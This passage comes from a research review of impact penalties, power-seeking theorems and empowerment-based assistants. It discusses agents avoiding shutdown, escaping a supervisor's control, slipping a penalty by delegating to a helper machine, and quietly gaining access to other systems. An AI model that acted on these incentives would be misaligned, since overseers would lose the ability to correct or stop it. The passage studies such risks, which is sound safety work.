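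They tested the idea in Overcooked, a game in which two agents make soup. One agent can get only tomatoes, the other only onions, and a soup needs three of the same ingredient. The pot they share is closer than their private pots, but either agent can ruin the other's soup there by adding the wrong ingredient. In 105 steps, the agents can make nine soups if one of them uses the shared pot, or eight if neither does.

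| | task reward | power over each agent |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 104.9 | 217 and 204 |
| penalty, λ = 0.25 | 94.4 | 86 and 77 |
| explosive version, no penalty | 104.7 | about 140,000 and 242,000 |
| explosive version, λ = 0.0001 | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

In the explosive version, mixing the wrong ingredients carries a penalty of 100,000. In both versions, the agents gave up about a tenth of their reward and became much less vulnerable to each other.

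This penalty would be dangerous if the partner were a human supervisor. Someone who can switch the agent off can greatly reduce its future reward, so by this definition she has a lot of power over it, and the penalty would give the agent a reason to escape her control. Li and Dennis tested only teams of artificial agents with a shared reward.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) kept the stepwise baseline but penalised only negative effects. An earlier version of AUP that also penalised only losses had failed the off-switch test.

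Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, changed more. They objected that AUP requires optimal values for every auxiliary reward, gives no principled way to choose λ and doesn't guarantee how often harm will occur. They kept the sum of absolute differences from a baseline action, but replaced attainable utilities with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models that judge honesty or harm. After each step, they adjust the weight:

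new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

Here α is the acceptable average loss and η is a step size. If both are 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a step with no loss lowers it by 0.01, so λ holds steady when one step in ten is a violation. They proved that the long-run average loss ends up at or below α if the baseline action is harmless and every other action receives some penalty.

They tried it on a text adventure from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which players can often gain by behaving badly:

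| | violations | game reward |
|---|---|---|
| always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| no penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The reward figures have error margins of 7 to 13 points, and a language model judged what counted as a violation. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes because it controls a long-run rate.

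The penalty also no longer measures power, because it depends on whether the overseers score an action differently from the baseline, whatever the action does to the agent's options. An action is penalised even if every overseer rates it better than the baseline. When an agent quietly gains access to another computer system, the penalty rises only if some overseer's score reflects it.

### Objections

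Some useful tasks require large changes. Making an omelette means breaking eggs, and a robot surgeon should improve its patients' prospects. With a suitable weight on the penalty, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. The right weight therefore depends on the size of the task's reward. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that penalising gains as well as losses hinders desirable change more than penalising losses alone. However, a designer who drops the penalty on gains to get more useful work also loses the protection for the off switch.

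An agent can also avoid the penalty by moving its power elsewhere, a loophole that Stuart Armstrong described in blog posts in 2020. Suppose a robot builds a helper machine. If the helper obeys the robot, the robot can attain far more than before, so AUP penalises building it. But if the helper pursues only the original task and ignores any other instructions from the robot, the robot's attainable utilities may hardly change, and AUP does not penalise anything the helper does. Calculating the penalty further into the future would capture some of the damage if the helper's work interferes with the auxiliary goals. The designer could also include the helper's attainable utilities in the penalty, but would first need a definition that distinguishes a helper from a tool or an unrelated agent.

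Some harms don't change an agent's options. A robot that publishes someone's medical records can still do everything it could do before. Turner and colleagues propose choosing auxiliary rewards that are relevant to the agent's work. An agent that has learned to handle vases, clean and operate equipment would then be penalised for actions that change its ability to do any of these. A reward for keeping records private would cover the medical records case, but somebody has to think of it, and a general penalty was meant to cover what the designer hadn't thought of.

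The most basic objection, made in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) and by Heitzig and Potham, is that the penalties protect the agent's own options. People benefit only as far as their options coincide with the agent's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, add that a person can lose influence while every state remains reachable. For example, if a robot resets a lamp whenever somebody uses the wall switch, the switch no longer does anything for that person. But the robot can still turn the lamp on or off, so relative reachability and AUP both give it a penalty of zero if we ignore delays.

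## Power as average optimal value, and the power-seeking theorems (2019–2026)

Attainable utility preservation uses a handful of auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues also defined a measure called POWER, which averages optimal value over many possible rewards. They wanted to know whether a capable agent would seek power whatever its goal, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had argued. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue a few means, such as staying alive and having resources, because these help with so many different ends. Other researchers thought this worry came from imagining AI systems as having human drives.

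### Calculating POWER

The POWER of a state s is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V_R(s) − R(s) ]

V_R(s) is the optimal value of state s under reward function R, R(s) is the immediate reward in s, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions.

Suppose every state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the occupant of room A moves to an end state and collects its reward at every step from then on. The better of the two end states has an average reward of 2/3. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, her optimal value in the room averages 6.5, of which 0.5 is the reward for standing in the room at the start. With γ at 0.99, it averages 66.5. She cannot change the 0.5, so the formula subtracts it. The remaining 6 and 66 differ only because a higher discount factor gives later rewards more weight, and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns both into 2/3.

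In room B, her best lever is worth 0.1 times the sum of the three rewards plus 0.7 times the largest. On average this is 0.15 + 0.525 = 0.675, slightly more than in room A. If each lever reached its own end state less than about 78% of the time, room A would have the higher average.

If the wiring decayed completely, room B would still score 0.5, the average reward of a person with no choice. A room with n perfectly reliable levers scores n/(n + 1), so a second lever adds 0.167 and a third adds only 0.083.

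A state's POWER depends on the distribution of rewards and on the discount factor γ. If the only reward function in the distribution rewards an agent for being switched off, the off state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. A patient agent, with γ close to 1, therefore loses almost no POWER by taking a step it can immediately undo.

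They prefer POWER to empowerment partly because empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and, in its usual form, ignores everything before the last step. Suppose a traveller eats lunch at one of two cafés and then sleeps at one of two hotels. Her empowerment over where she sleeps is 1 bit even if each café sends its customers to a different hotel. Her POWER is higher if she can choose the hotel separately, because she can then have both the lunch and the hotel she likes best. They concede that a version of empowerment covering the whole path might remove the difference.

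POWER has its own weakness, which is that it assumes the agent acts optimally. Some policy leads any lottery player to buy the winning ticket, so under POWER every player would count as able to win. Turner and colleagues propose replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. In their example, an agent can go left, where it can easily reach two end states, or right, where there are three. Two of the three on the right each require one particular action out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰, so the agent will almost certainly never find them. With uniform rewards, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. Counting only the end states the agent can realistically find, the values are 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right.

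### What "most reward functions" means

Suppose a cleaning robot can switch itself off for good or go into a lobby. From the lobby it can reach either of two docks and stay there. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so the lobby doesn't matter. Let the rewards be 10, 5 and 0, and consider every way of assigning them to the three final states:

| off | dock 1 | dock 2 | best choice |
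|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | switch off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | switch off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | stay on |

The set of all such rearrangements is the orbit of the reward function. Staying on is best in four of the six cases. Turner and colleagues use "most" to refer to this kind of count. An action tends to be optimal if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements make that action better than the alternative as make it worse. They compare this to a vote in which each rearrangement counts once.

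The main theorem uses the share of time that an agent ends up spending in each state. It might spend all its time at dock 1, for example, or half in each of two states that it alternates between. Let D and D′ be two sets of such long-run patterns. D contains a copy of D′ if swapping some pairs of states turns every pattern in D′ into a pattern in D. If it does, and if these patterns share no states with any other pattern worth choosing, then

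P(D) ≥ P(D′) for most distributions of rewards

where P(D) is the probability that a pattern in D earns the highest average reward. Here "most" again refers to a vote among the rearrangements of each distribution. The theorem also covers a single known reward function, since that is a distribution with only one member.

Swapping the rewards of "off" and dock 1 turns any reward function that makes switching off the best choice into one that makes staying on the best choice. No two reward functions turn into the same one, so staying on is best for at least as many reward functions as switching off. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as one state that the agent can never leave, while an agent that stays on can usually settle in many others. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid shutdown. The result concerns where an agent ends up, so it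 doesn't rule out pausing for a while in a state that it can leave.

The probability that the robot should switch itself off also depends on its patience. If the lobby has a random reward too and all rewards are uniform and independent, this probability is 1/2 − γ/6. A completely impatient robot (γ = 0) only compares the off state with the lobby, so it is equally likely to choose either. As γ approaches 1, the probability falls to 1/3. Turner and colleagues' results for agents that discount the future need a stricter symmetry, in which the options match step by step and not only in the long run. The researchers acknowledge that few environments have it.

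### More POWER is not always the better choice

An action that leads to more POWER is not necessarily optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues show this with a small world in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

A simple world gives the same figures. A patient traveller can walk to an inn or to a crossroads. At the inn, she can stay for good or go on to the crossroads. From the crossroads, she can go to either of two villages, where she stays. She has three places to settle from the inn and two from the crossroads, so their POWER is 3/4 and 2/3 respectively. But she should go to the inn only if it is the best of the three places, which happens one time in three. Otherwise the inn only delays her arrival at a village she likes better.

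POWER and the vote also rank the two rooms differently. POWER averages how good the best outcome is, while the vote counts how often an action is best. If only the end states have rewards, and these are independent and uniform, room A is the better choice for 51.3% of reward functions, but room B has more POWER because its margin is larger when it is the better choice. The two measures agree when an agent makes an irreversible choice between two branches, the branches share no final states, and one contains a copy of the other.

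### From optimal agents to trained ones

Trained neural networks are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They consider any decision procedure with settings that somebody can change, such as a reward function. They call the procedure retargetable if, for each setting that leads it to choose A, n rearrangements of that setting lead it to choose B, and no two settings share any of these rearrangements. At least n times as many settings then lead to B as to A.

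Their first example is Pac-Man, who can die to a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If he maximises utility, two rearrangements favour death and four favour survival, as with the robot. A procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1 is also retargetable, even though it doesn't maximise anything. A procedure that always chooses death, whatever its settings, is not retargetable.

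It also matters whether the settings rank moves or the situations they lead to. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can begin by going up, down, left or right, or by jumping. Suppose every first move but "down" were fatal. A procedure that ranks the five moves directly would choose a fatal one under most settings. A procedure that ranks the situations the player could end up in would tend to keep the player alive, because survival leads to many more of them.

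Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods are more retargetable. DQN, an early deep-learning method, never learned to leave the game's first room, so no choice of reward could make it leave. A method that explores well can learn to fetch a sword from another room if the sword is worth more than the key in the first. If the key is worth more, swapping the two values would be enough to send the agent out of the room. They speculate from this that sufficiently advanced training will, for most reward functions, produce agents that seek power in the real world. Their evidence is an argument about one game, and they didn't train any agents to test it.

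Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study how training affects power-seeking. An agent may learn a goal that fits all its training but isn't the one its designers intended. In the game CoinRun, for example, agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level learned to run to the end, and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Krakovna and Kramar consider all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Rewards for situations that never came up in training can take any value without changing that behaviour.

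They then put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. They take a reward function that makes shutdown the best choice and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could keep returning to. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other many times, so it prefers to carry on if the discounted number of visits to that state is more than 1. For a state that the agent reaches on its tenth step and then never leaves, this holds for any discount factor above about 0.82. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the rearranged goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% for nine states.

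The percentage depends on strong assumptions, most of which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent has to learn a goal, and training has to pick that goal at random from all the goals that fit its training. No state from training can be reachable from the new situation. Shutdown must never have occurred in training, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent whose designers regularly switched it off while training it. Rewards also can't be negative, because an agent that loses a point for every step it runs would have a reason to prefer shutdown.

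### Are random goals a guide to real ones?

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also assumes random desires but reaches a more modest conclusion, that an agent with such desires is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow replied to readers of an earlier draft that an action which opens up more choices has more plans in its favour but also tends to leave more to chance, and that he didn't know which effect would be stronger in a particular decision. In the example of the two rooms, room B offers more levers but leaves more to chance. Gallow also challenged anyone who objected to his probability distribution over desires to propose a better one.

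Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, requires only that the distribution over agents' utilities treat all outcomes alike, rule out no possible set of utilities, and give zero probability to an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. He compares situations by the lotteries they offer, where a lottery gives a probability to each final outcome. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, and some more, an agent drawn at random from the distribution is more likely than not to choose it. If it also allows a small shift in any direction from every lottery in the other, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept some risk of a bad outcome to get there. Surviving usually gives an agent more power in this sense, assuming it could do nothing and so get whatever would have happened without it.

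Tarsney acknowledges that real choices are seldom so clear-cut, because they nearly always close some options while opening others. He widens the comparison by letting outcomes swap places, as Turner and colleagues do, but he also proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one does better with the first option, because it gets what it wants for certain instead of with probability 11/12, while an agent that wants exactly one outcome does better with the second, because its chance is 1/4 instead of 1/9.

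The order of the two rooms reverses for the same reason. When the occupant had an even chance of liking each end state, room B scored slightly higher under Kreps's formula, which matches POWER if she gets a reward of 1 for an end state she likes and 0 otherwise. If the chance is 0.9, room A has the higher POWER, 0.99 against 0.969, because an occupant who likes most end states needs to avoid the occasional bad one, and room A lets her do that. If the chance is only 0.1, room B has the higher POWER, 0.22 against 0.19.

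The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility prefers anything else to it, whatever its goals. Tarsney therefore thinks we could learn a lot from the thesis about AI systems with a real chance of near-absolute power, but perhaps little about AI systems facing many rivals, where seeking power is risky and takes a lot of resources. He also thinks exact probabilities matter less than they might seem to, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry.

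In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to do without random goals. According to Clark, Gallow thinks a random agent is no more likely than not to choose to promote its own survival. Clark replies that if a goal takes time to achieve and the agent is settled on it, an early shutdown makes success less likely by definition. This removes the need to choose a distribution over goals but, as Clark concedes, it gives only the direction of the incentive, not its size. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that is unsure of its goal and regards being overruled as useful evidence about it.

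### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that this is enough to support the argument that AI systems will seize power and cause a catastrophe. Money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument needs agents that would pursue power even if this permanently disempowered humanity, and he finds nothing in Turner and colleagues' theorems to support that.

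Thorstad objects in part that the theorems don't address human disempowerment. An agent that avoids shutdown may do so to benefit humanity or save whales. Turner and colleagues connect their results to human disempowerment only through a conjecture that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad is right that the case for disempowerment depends heavily on this conjecture and that Turner and colleagues don't prove it.

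He also points out that a designer could change the result by changing how shutdown is represented. Suppose that instead of a single off state, the cleaning robot can enter "Dreamland", a group of eight connected states where it harmlessly counts sheep and from which it can never return. There are now eight final states in Dreamland and two docks, so the best state is in Dreamland for 80% of the rearrangements. If the number of states is a good guide to the robot's behaviour, this is an easy fix for shutdown avoidance. One could object that the robot would treat the eight ways of counting sheep as much the same, but that would mean the number of states wasn't a good guide to begin with.

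The sensible reply is to count similar outcomes as one, as Pattanaik and Xu proposed for options. But deciding which outcomes are similar requires some knowledge of the agent's goals, which the theorem was supposed to work without.

Thorstad's most important objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about the agent. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the things he could do to her, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

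Krakovna and Kramar's theorem answers part of this, because it rearranges only the rewards that training left open. But it still assumes that training picks among them at random. A person who has learned not to rob old ladies doesn't have random views about robbing old men, and an AI system's values may also carry over to new situations. How well they carry over is an empirical question that counting rewards can't settle. As evidence, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, since a system's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what it does when it has a task and the means to carry it out.

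Turner had narrowed the claim by 2022. In a footnote to their paper, he and Tadepalli explain that they use "reward function" loosely for whatever goals a trained agent has. Rewards change a network during training, but they don't ensure that it will pursue reward in situations unlike those it trained in. On this view, a theorem about agents that maximise reward doesn't by itself describe trained systems. Turner and Tadepalli still thought that different rewards would probably train different goals into an agent, so their theorem could still apply, but they labelled this speculation. They also listed cases where their results would not be concerning, including an agent whose interests match ours and a procedure that nobody can retarget.

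### Power over other agents

POWER measures one agent at a time, so an agent could gain POWER without anyone else losing any. Turner and colleagues left open the question of when an agent that seeks POWER will disempower others. In 2022, Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI released a set of software tools called POWERplay. According to Clark, it measures incentives to seek POWER in small simulated worlds, including some with several agents.

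Tarsney gives an example in which power isn't scarce. A group of friends is ordering a pizza, and they all happen to want mushrooms and green peppers. They are also so deferential that if any of them suggested something else, the others would agree, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and none of them would give way, one friend could be sure of getting her choice only if the others couldn't stop her. Tarsney thinks that in such conflicts power must be at least partly a contest, and that an agent seeking it will also tend to try to disempower others.

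## Assistants trained to raise a person's empowerment (2020–2026)

If having more options helps with most goals, then one way to help someone whose goals you don't know is to give them more options and let them choose. The argument for worrying about power-seeking AI systems therefore also suggests a way to build helpful ones. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) cite Turner and colleagues' theorems in support of this idea in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. They accept that giving a particular person more options can fail to help, because the theorems cover most goals but not all.

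The usual alternative to raising a person's empowerment is to work out what she wants. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows, and the machine infers it from her behaviour. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *AvE* that people don't always act as the machine's model assumes, and that the person's goal may not be among those the machine considers. In their example, a robot controls four doors and a person wants to go through door C. The robot wrongly infers that she wants B and opens it. A robot that raises her empowerment would open both B and C, but would have no reason to open A, which is too small for her, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

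### The spread of places a person could end up

AvE stands for "assistance via empowerment". It adds a term for the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward:

R = R_original + c · E_human

R_original covers general aims such as avoiding collisions, and c is the weight on empowerment. In small grids, Du and colleagues simulated 1,000 random runs from a state and took the logarithm of the number of different final states. In continuous worlds they used a proxy that needed less computation, the variance of the final states over a few random runs.

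The variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. Someone who can reach either of two points 10 metres apart has a variance of 25 and 1 bit of empowerment. Someone who can reach any of 11 points spaced a metre apart along the same line has a variance of 10 but 3.46 bits of empowerment. Random gusts of wind also raise the variance without giving anyone more control, so Du and colleagues assume that noise is small and the same everywhere.

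They first tested the idea on a simulated person trapped by blocks that only the assistant could move. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which the person reached her goal, with the average number of steps in the successful runs:

| assistant | trapped in a corner | trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.4) | 100% (2.6) |
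| infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.5) | 55% (3.3) |
| infers the goal from every cell in the grid | 90% (4.4) | 50% (2.3) |
| raises empowerment | 100% (5.2) | 100% (4.8) |
| raises the variance proxy | 99% (8.8) | 100% (6.7) |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, so the assistant learned nothing new. The empowerment methods almost entirely avoided this problem, but they were slower, and goal inference worked better when its list of possible goals was short and correct.

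Du and colleagues then tested the variance proxy with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each player flew with a copilot, a neural network that could change the player's commands. The copilot earned a reward for landing at the flags, but its input didn't include their location. One version had only this reward, and the other also had a small empowerment bonus. Players flew 50 games with each version, in an order that varied between players. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001).

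The copilot with the bonus learned to slow and steady the lander. Players rated their own control at 4.7 out of 7 with it and 3.6 without, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Some comments suggested that the steadier copilot left players less control over the side thrusters. The proxy can't measure this loss, because the player and the copilot steer the same craft and the variance depends only on where the craft could go. When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

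### Counting another agent's choices

AvE needs a simulator in which to try out the person's actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted an assistant that could learn by watching, so they defined three measures of another agent's choice:

- Discrete choice is the number of states the agent could be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of its state after n steps, given how it normally acts.
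- Immediate choice is the entropy of its next action.

Entropic choice is at most the logarithm of discrete choice. In a deterministic world, entropic choice equals the agent's effective empowerment. The assistant's movements also change the state of the world, so Franzmeyer and colleagues calculate the entropy given the assistant's actions. Otherwise, the assistant could raise the score by moving at random.

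Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the measures on two grids. In one, the other agent could reach an apple only if the assistant stood on a switch that held a door open. In the other, the apple lay in a dead end that the assistant could block. An assistant with a long horizon and a high discount factor held the door open and left the dead end clear. With a short horizon and the same discount factor, it blocked the dead end, because an agent inside has few choices. AvE opened the door only with a horizon of three steps, and with that horizon it also blocked the dead end. They suspect that AvE's proxy partly counts the assistant's own options.

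Franzmeyer and colleagues used only immediate choice for two larger games. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the assistant did about as well as one trained on the other agent's reward. In a game of tag, three assistants learned to shield a runner, and the pursuers caught the runner less often than when the assistants were trained on the runner's own reward. The researchers think this is because a runner is caught only occasionally, whereas its choice changes at every step. In both games they calculated immediate choice directly from the other agent's policy, so the results don't show how well an assistant could estimate it by watching.

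Immediate choice is highest when an agent has no preference between its actions. An agent locked in a bare cell, where its actions make no difference, might act completely at random and get the maximum score. Franzmeyer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that different actions lead to different states, and report that exceptions to their assumptions did no harm in their games.

### Effective empowerment and reward

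Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained an assistant to maximise the person's effective empowerment, added up over time:

Σ γᵗ I(person's action at step t ; later state)

The later state comes after a random, usually short delay. Because the calculation uses the person's actual behaviour, the assistant gets no reward for opening a door that she never uses.

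Their algorithm, ESR, trains two contrastive scores, one with the person's latest action and one without it, as EELMA later did for language-model agents. The assistant's reward is the first score minus the second. If the person's action made a later state four times as likely, the reward is 2 bits. The assistant is trained on this reward by reinforcement learning while the algorithm collects new interactions and updates the scores.

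On Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, ESR and AvE ended up about equal. With five, seven or ten blocks, ESR did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested ESR in Overcooked, with a partner trained to imitate recorded human players. The team's rewards were:

| kitchen | ESR | infers the reward | AvE | random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
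| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR was best in every kitchen, but none of the other methods clearly beat the random assistant in any of them. In Coordination Ring, the ESR assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, although filling another pot that was nearly full might have produced soup sooner.

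Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment E and the person's average reward J, on a scale from 0 to 1:

J ≥ (e/β) √E

Here β measures how consistently she chooses the better action, and E is in natural-logarithm units. If E is 1 and β is 5, her average reward is at least 0.54. If β is 10, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.27, so the guarantee is weaker for people who choose better.

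The result requires a long enough horizon and two further assumptions. The first is that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. Real goals aren't, since cooks want soup in a bowl far more often than on the floor. The second is that every state can be reached, which the proof uses to treat the distant future as independent of the present. This leaves out irreversible losses, which an assistant should be most careful about. Myers and colleagues didn't test ESR with real people or with bystanders. Yang and colleagues found that such an assistant can reduce bystanders' empowerment.

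### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

Programmers often accept a long suggestion from an AI assistant and then have to fix the part based on a wrong guess. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tried to teach an assistant to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

The Empower method learns from finished programs, without user ratings. It cuts each program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the following text is, given the text before the cut. It then selects the longest stretch of that text, starting at the cut, whose total probability is above 2^(−η), where the designer sets the threshold η. The assistant learns to write exactly that stretch and then stop.

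For example, a programmer has typed "for i", and the rest of the program is known. With made-up probabilities, the calculation might go like this:

| next piece of code | probability | running product |
|---|---|---|
| in | 0.99 | 0.990 |
| range | 0.95 | 0.941 |
| ( | 0.99 | 0.931 |
| n | 0.90 | 0.838 |
| ): | 0.97 | 0.813 |
| total | 0.30 | 0.244 |
| += | 0.80 | 0.195 |
| a | 0.35 | 0.068 |
| [i] | 0.85 | 0.058 |

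With η = 0.32, the product must stay above 0.80, so the suggestion finishes the first line and leaves the body of the loop to the programmer. With η = 4, the product only has to stay above 0.0625, so the suggestion continues as far as "a".

The link to empowerment is an upper bound. The information that the programmer's next piece of code carries about the later text is

I(next piece ; later text) = H(next piece) − H(next piece | later text) ≤ H(next piece)

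If a model can predict what a person will write, the entropy H of that text is small, so writing it gives her little effective empowerment. The assistant should therefore write it for her, so she can focus on the parts where her choices make a difference.

The bound doesn't work in the other direction, because a choice that is hard to predict may not matter. Whether a programmer calls a variable "total" or "result" makes no difference to what the program does. Empower estimates the entropy from a single example. If a programmer would write one thing 90% of the time and another 10%, the entropy is 0.469 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits when she makes the usual choice and 3.32 when she doesn't. The threshold can also end a suggestion where there is no real choice to make. If every piece had a probability of 0.97, a threshold of 0.32 would end the suggestion after seven pieces.

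### Simulated programmers and 18 real ones

Empower is meant for human-written text, but in the experiments a language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the training programs. They were attempts at 4,138 problems from the competitive programming site Codeforces, and Ellis and colleagues kept the incorrect attempts too.

In the first experiment, Gemma-3-27B also simulated the programmer. On each of 554 problems, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and added up to ten tokens of its own, for up to 50 rounds. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems when the assistant was trained with Empower, against 7.0% with the best baseline. The baselines included untrained assistants and assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. With two other assistant models, the pairs solved 17.8% and 17.0% with Empower, against 10.1% with the best baseline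 in both cases.

When the larger Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer, Empower still solved the most problems, but the programmer accepted its suggestions less often than those of an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens. The tables compare the assistants only with each other, not with a programmer working alone, so they don't show whether any of them helped.

For the second experiment, Ellis and colleagues recruited 18 people. Each worked on one of two Python problems, simulating either a player on a grid with lava or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They spent 25 minutes without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants were Llama-3.1-8B, one trained with Empower and the other without that training and limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

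| | Empower | untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| made more relevant suggestions | 61% | 39% |
| suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 people preferred Empower (p = 0.015 in a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give 0.031). The difference in relevance was not significant (p = 0.24). Empower's acceptance rate was 31% higher in relative terms (p = 0.0002), but it made far fewer suggestions, so each person accepted only about 17 of them, compared with about 21 from the other assistant. Ellis and colleagues did not report whether people solved more problems or worked faster with Empower.

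The study used η = 4, which people in a pilot study tended to prefer, whereas the simulations used 0.32. The assistant that people liked had therefore learned to write continuations whose exact wording could have a probability as low as one in 16, which are much less obvious than the ones in the simulations. The lay summary of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, in its version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, interprets the result as showing that people like an assistant that does the "easy tasks" and leaves them the interesting work. That is plausible, but people may simply have liked shorter and less frequent interruptions.

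### How far the proxies are from channel capacity

The two rooms show what most of these proxies leave out. Here are their scores in bits for an occupant who pulls each lever equally often, with a third column for room B after its wiring has decayed completely:

| | room A | room B | room B, decayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| channel capacity | 1 | 0.663 | 0 |
| log of the number of end states (Du and colleagues) | 1 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
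| entropic choice (Franzmeyer and colleagues) | 1 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| effective empowerment (Myers and colleagues) | 1 | 0.663 | 0 |
| entropy of the next action (Ellis and colleagues) | 1 | 1.585 | 1.585 |

Under three of the four proxies, an assistant would gain nothing by repairing the decayed wiring. Effective empowerment matches channel capacity here only because the occupant pulls each lever equally often.

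This weakness mattered little in the grid experiments, because blocks and doors are reliable. The assistants did change what the other agent could reach, so the results are fair evidence that widening someone's options helps when she is trapped or shut out. They are much weaker evidence about which measure of options to use, since every measure in the table favours freeing a trapped person.

Another problem with the proxies that depend on a person's behaviour is that an assistant can raise them by getting her to vary her actions more, without giving her any new abilities.

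Channel capacity itself would be useless as a training signal for the coding assistant. A programmer can type anything, so the number of different texts she could produce with her next 100 tokens is the same whatever the file already contains. An assistant trained to raise that number would have no reason to write a loop for her. Empower gives the assistant something to learn only because it uses what she is likely to write instead of everything she could write. Its user study is evidence for a sensible rule, which is to write the predictable part and stop when unsure. A designer who wanted the assistant to make fewer wrong guesses could have reached the same rule without the concept of empowerment.

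## How maximising human empowerment goes wrong (2022–2026)

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposed that AI systems more capable than people should have human empowerment as their goal. This applies the idea behind Franzmeyer and colleagues' assistant to much more powerful systems. Like Klyubin and colleagues, he thinks evolution gave living things drives that tend to increase their options, and he counts curiosity and the wish for status among them. He also relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, which he takes to mean that gaining power is part of nearly any good long-term plan.

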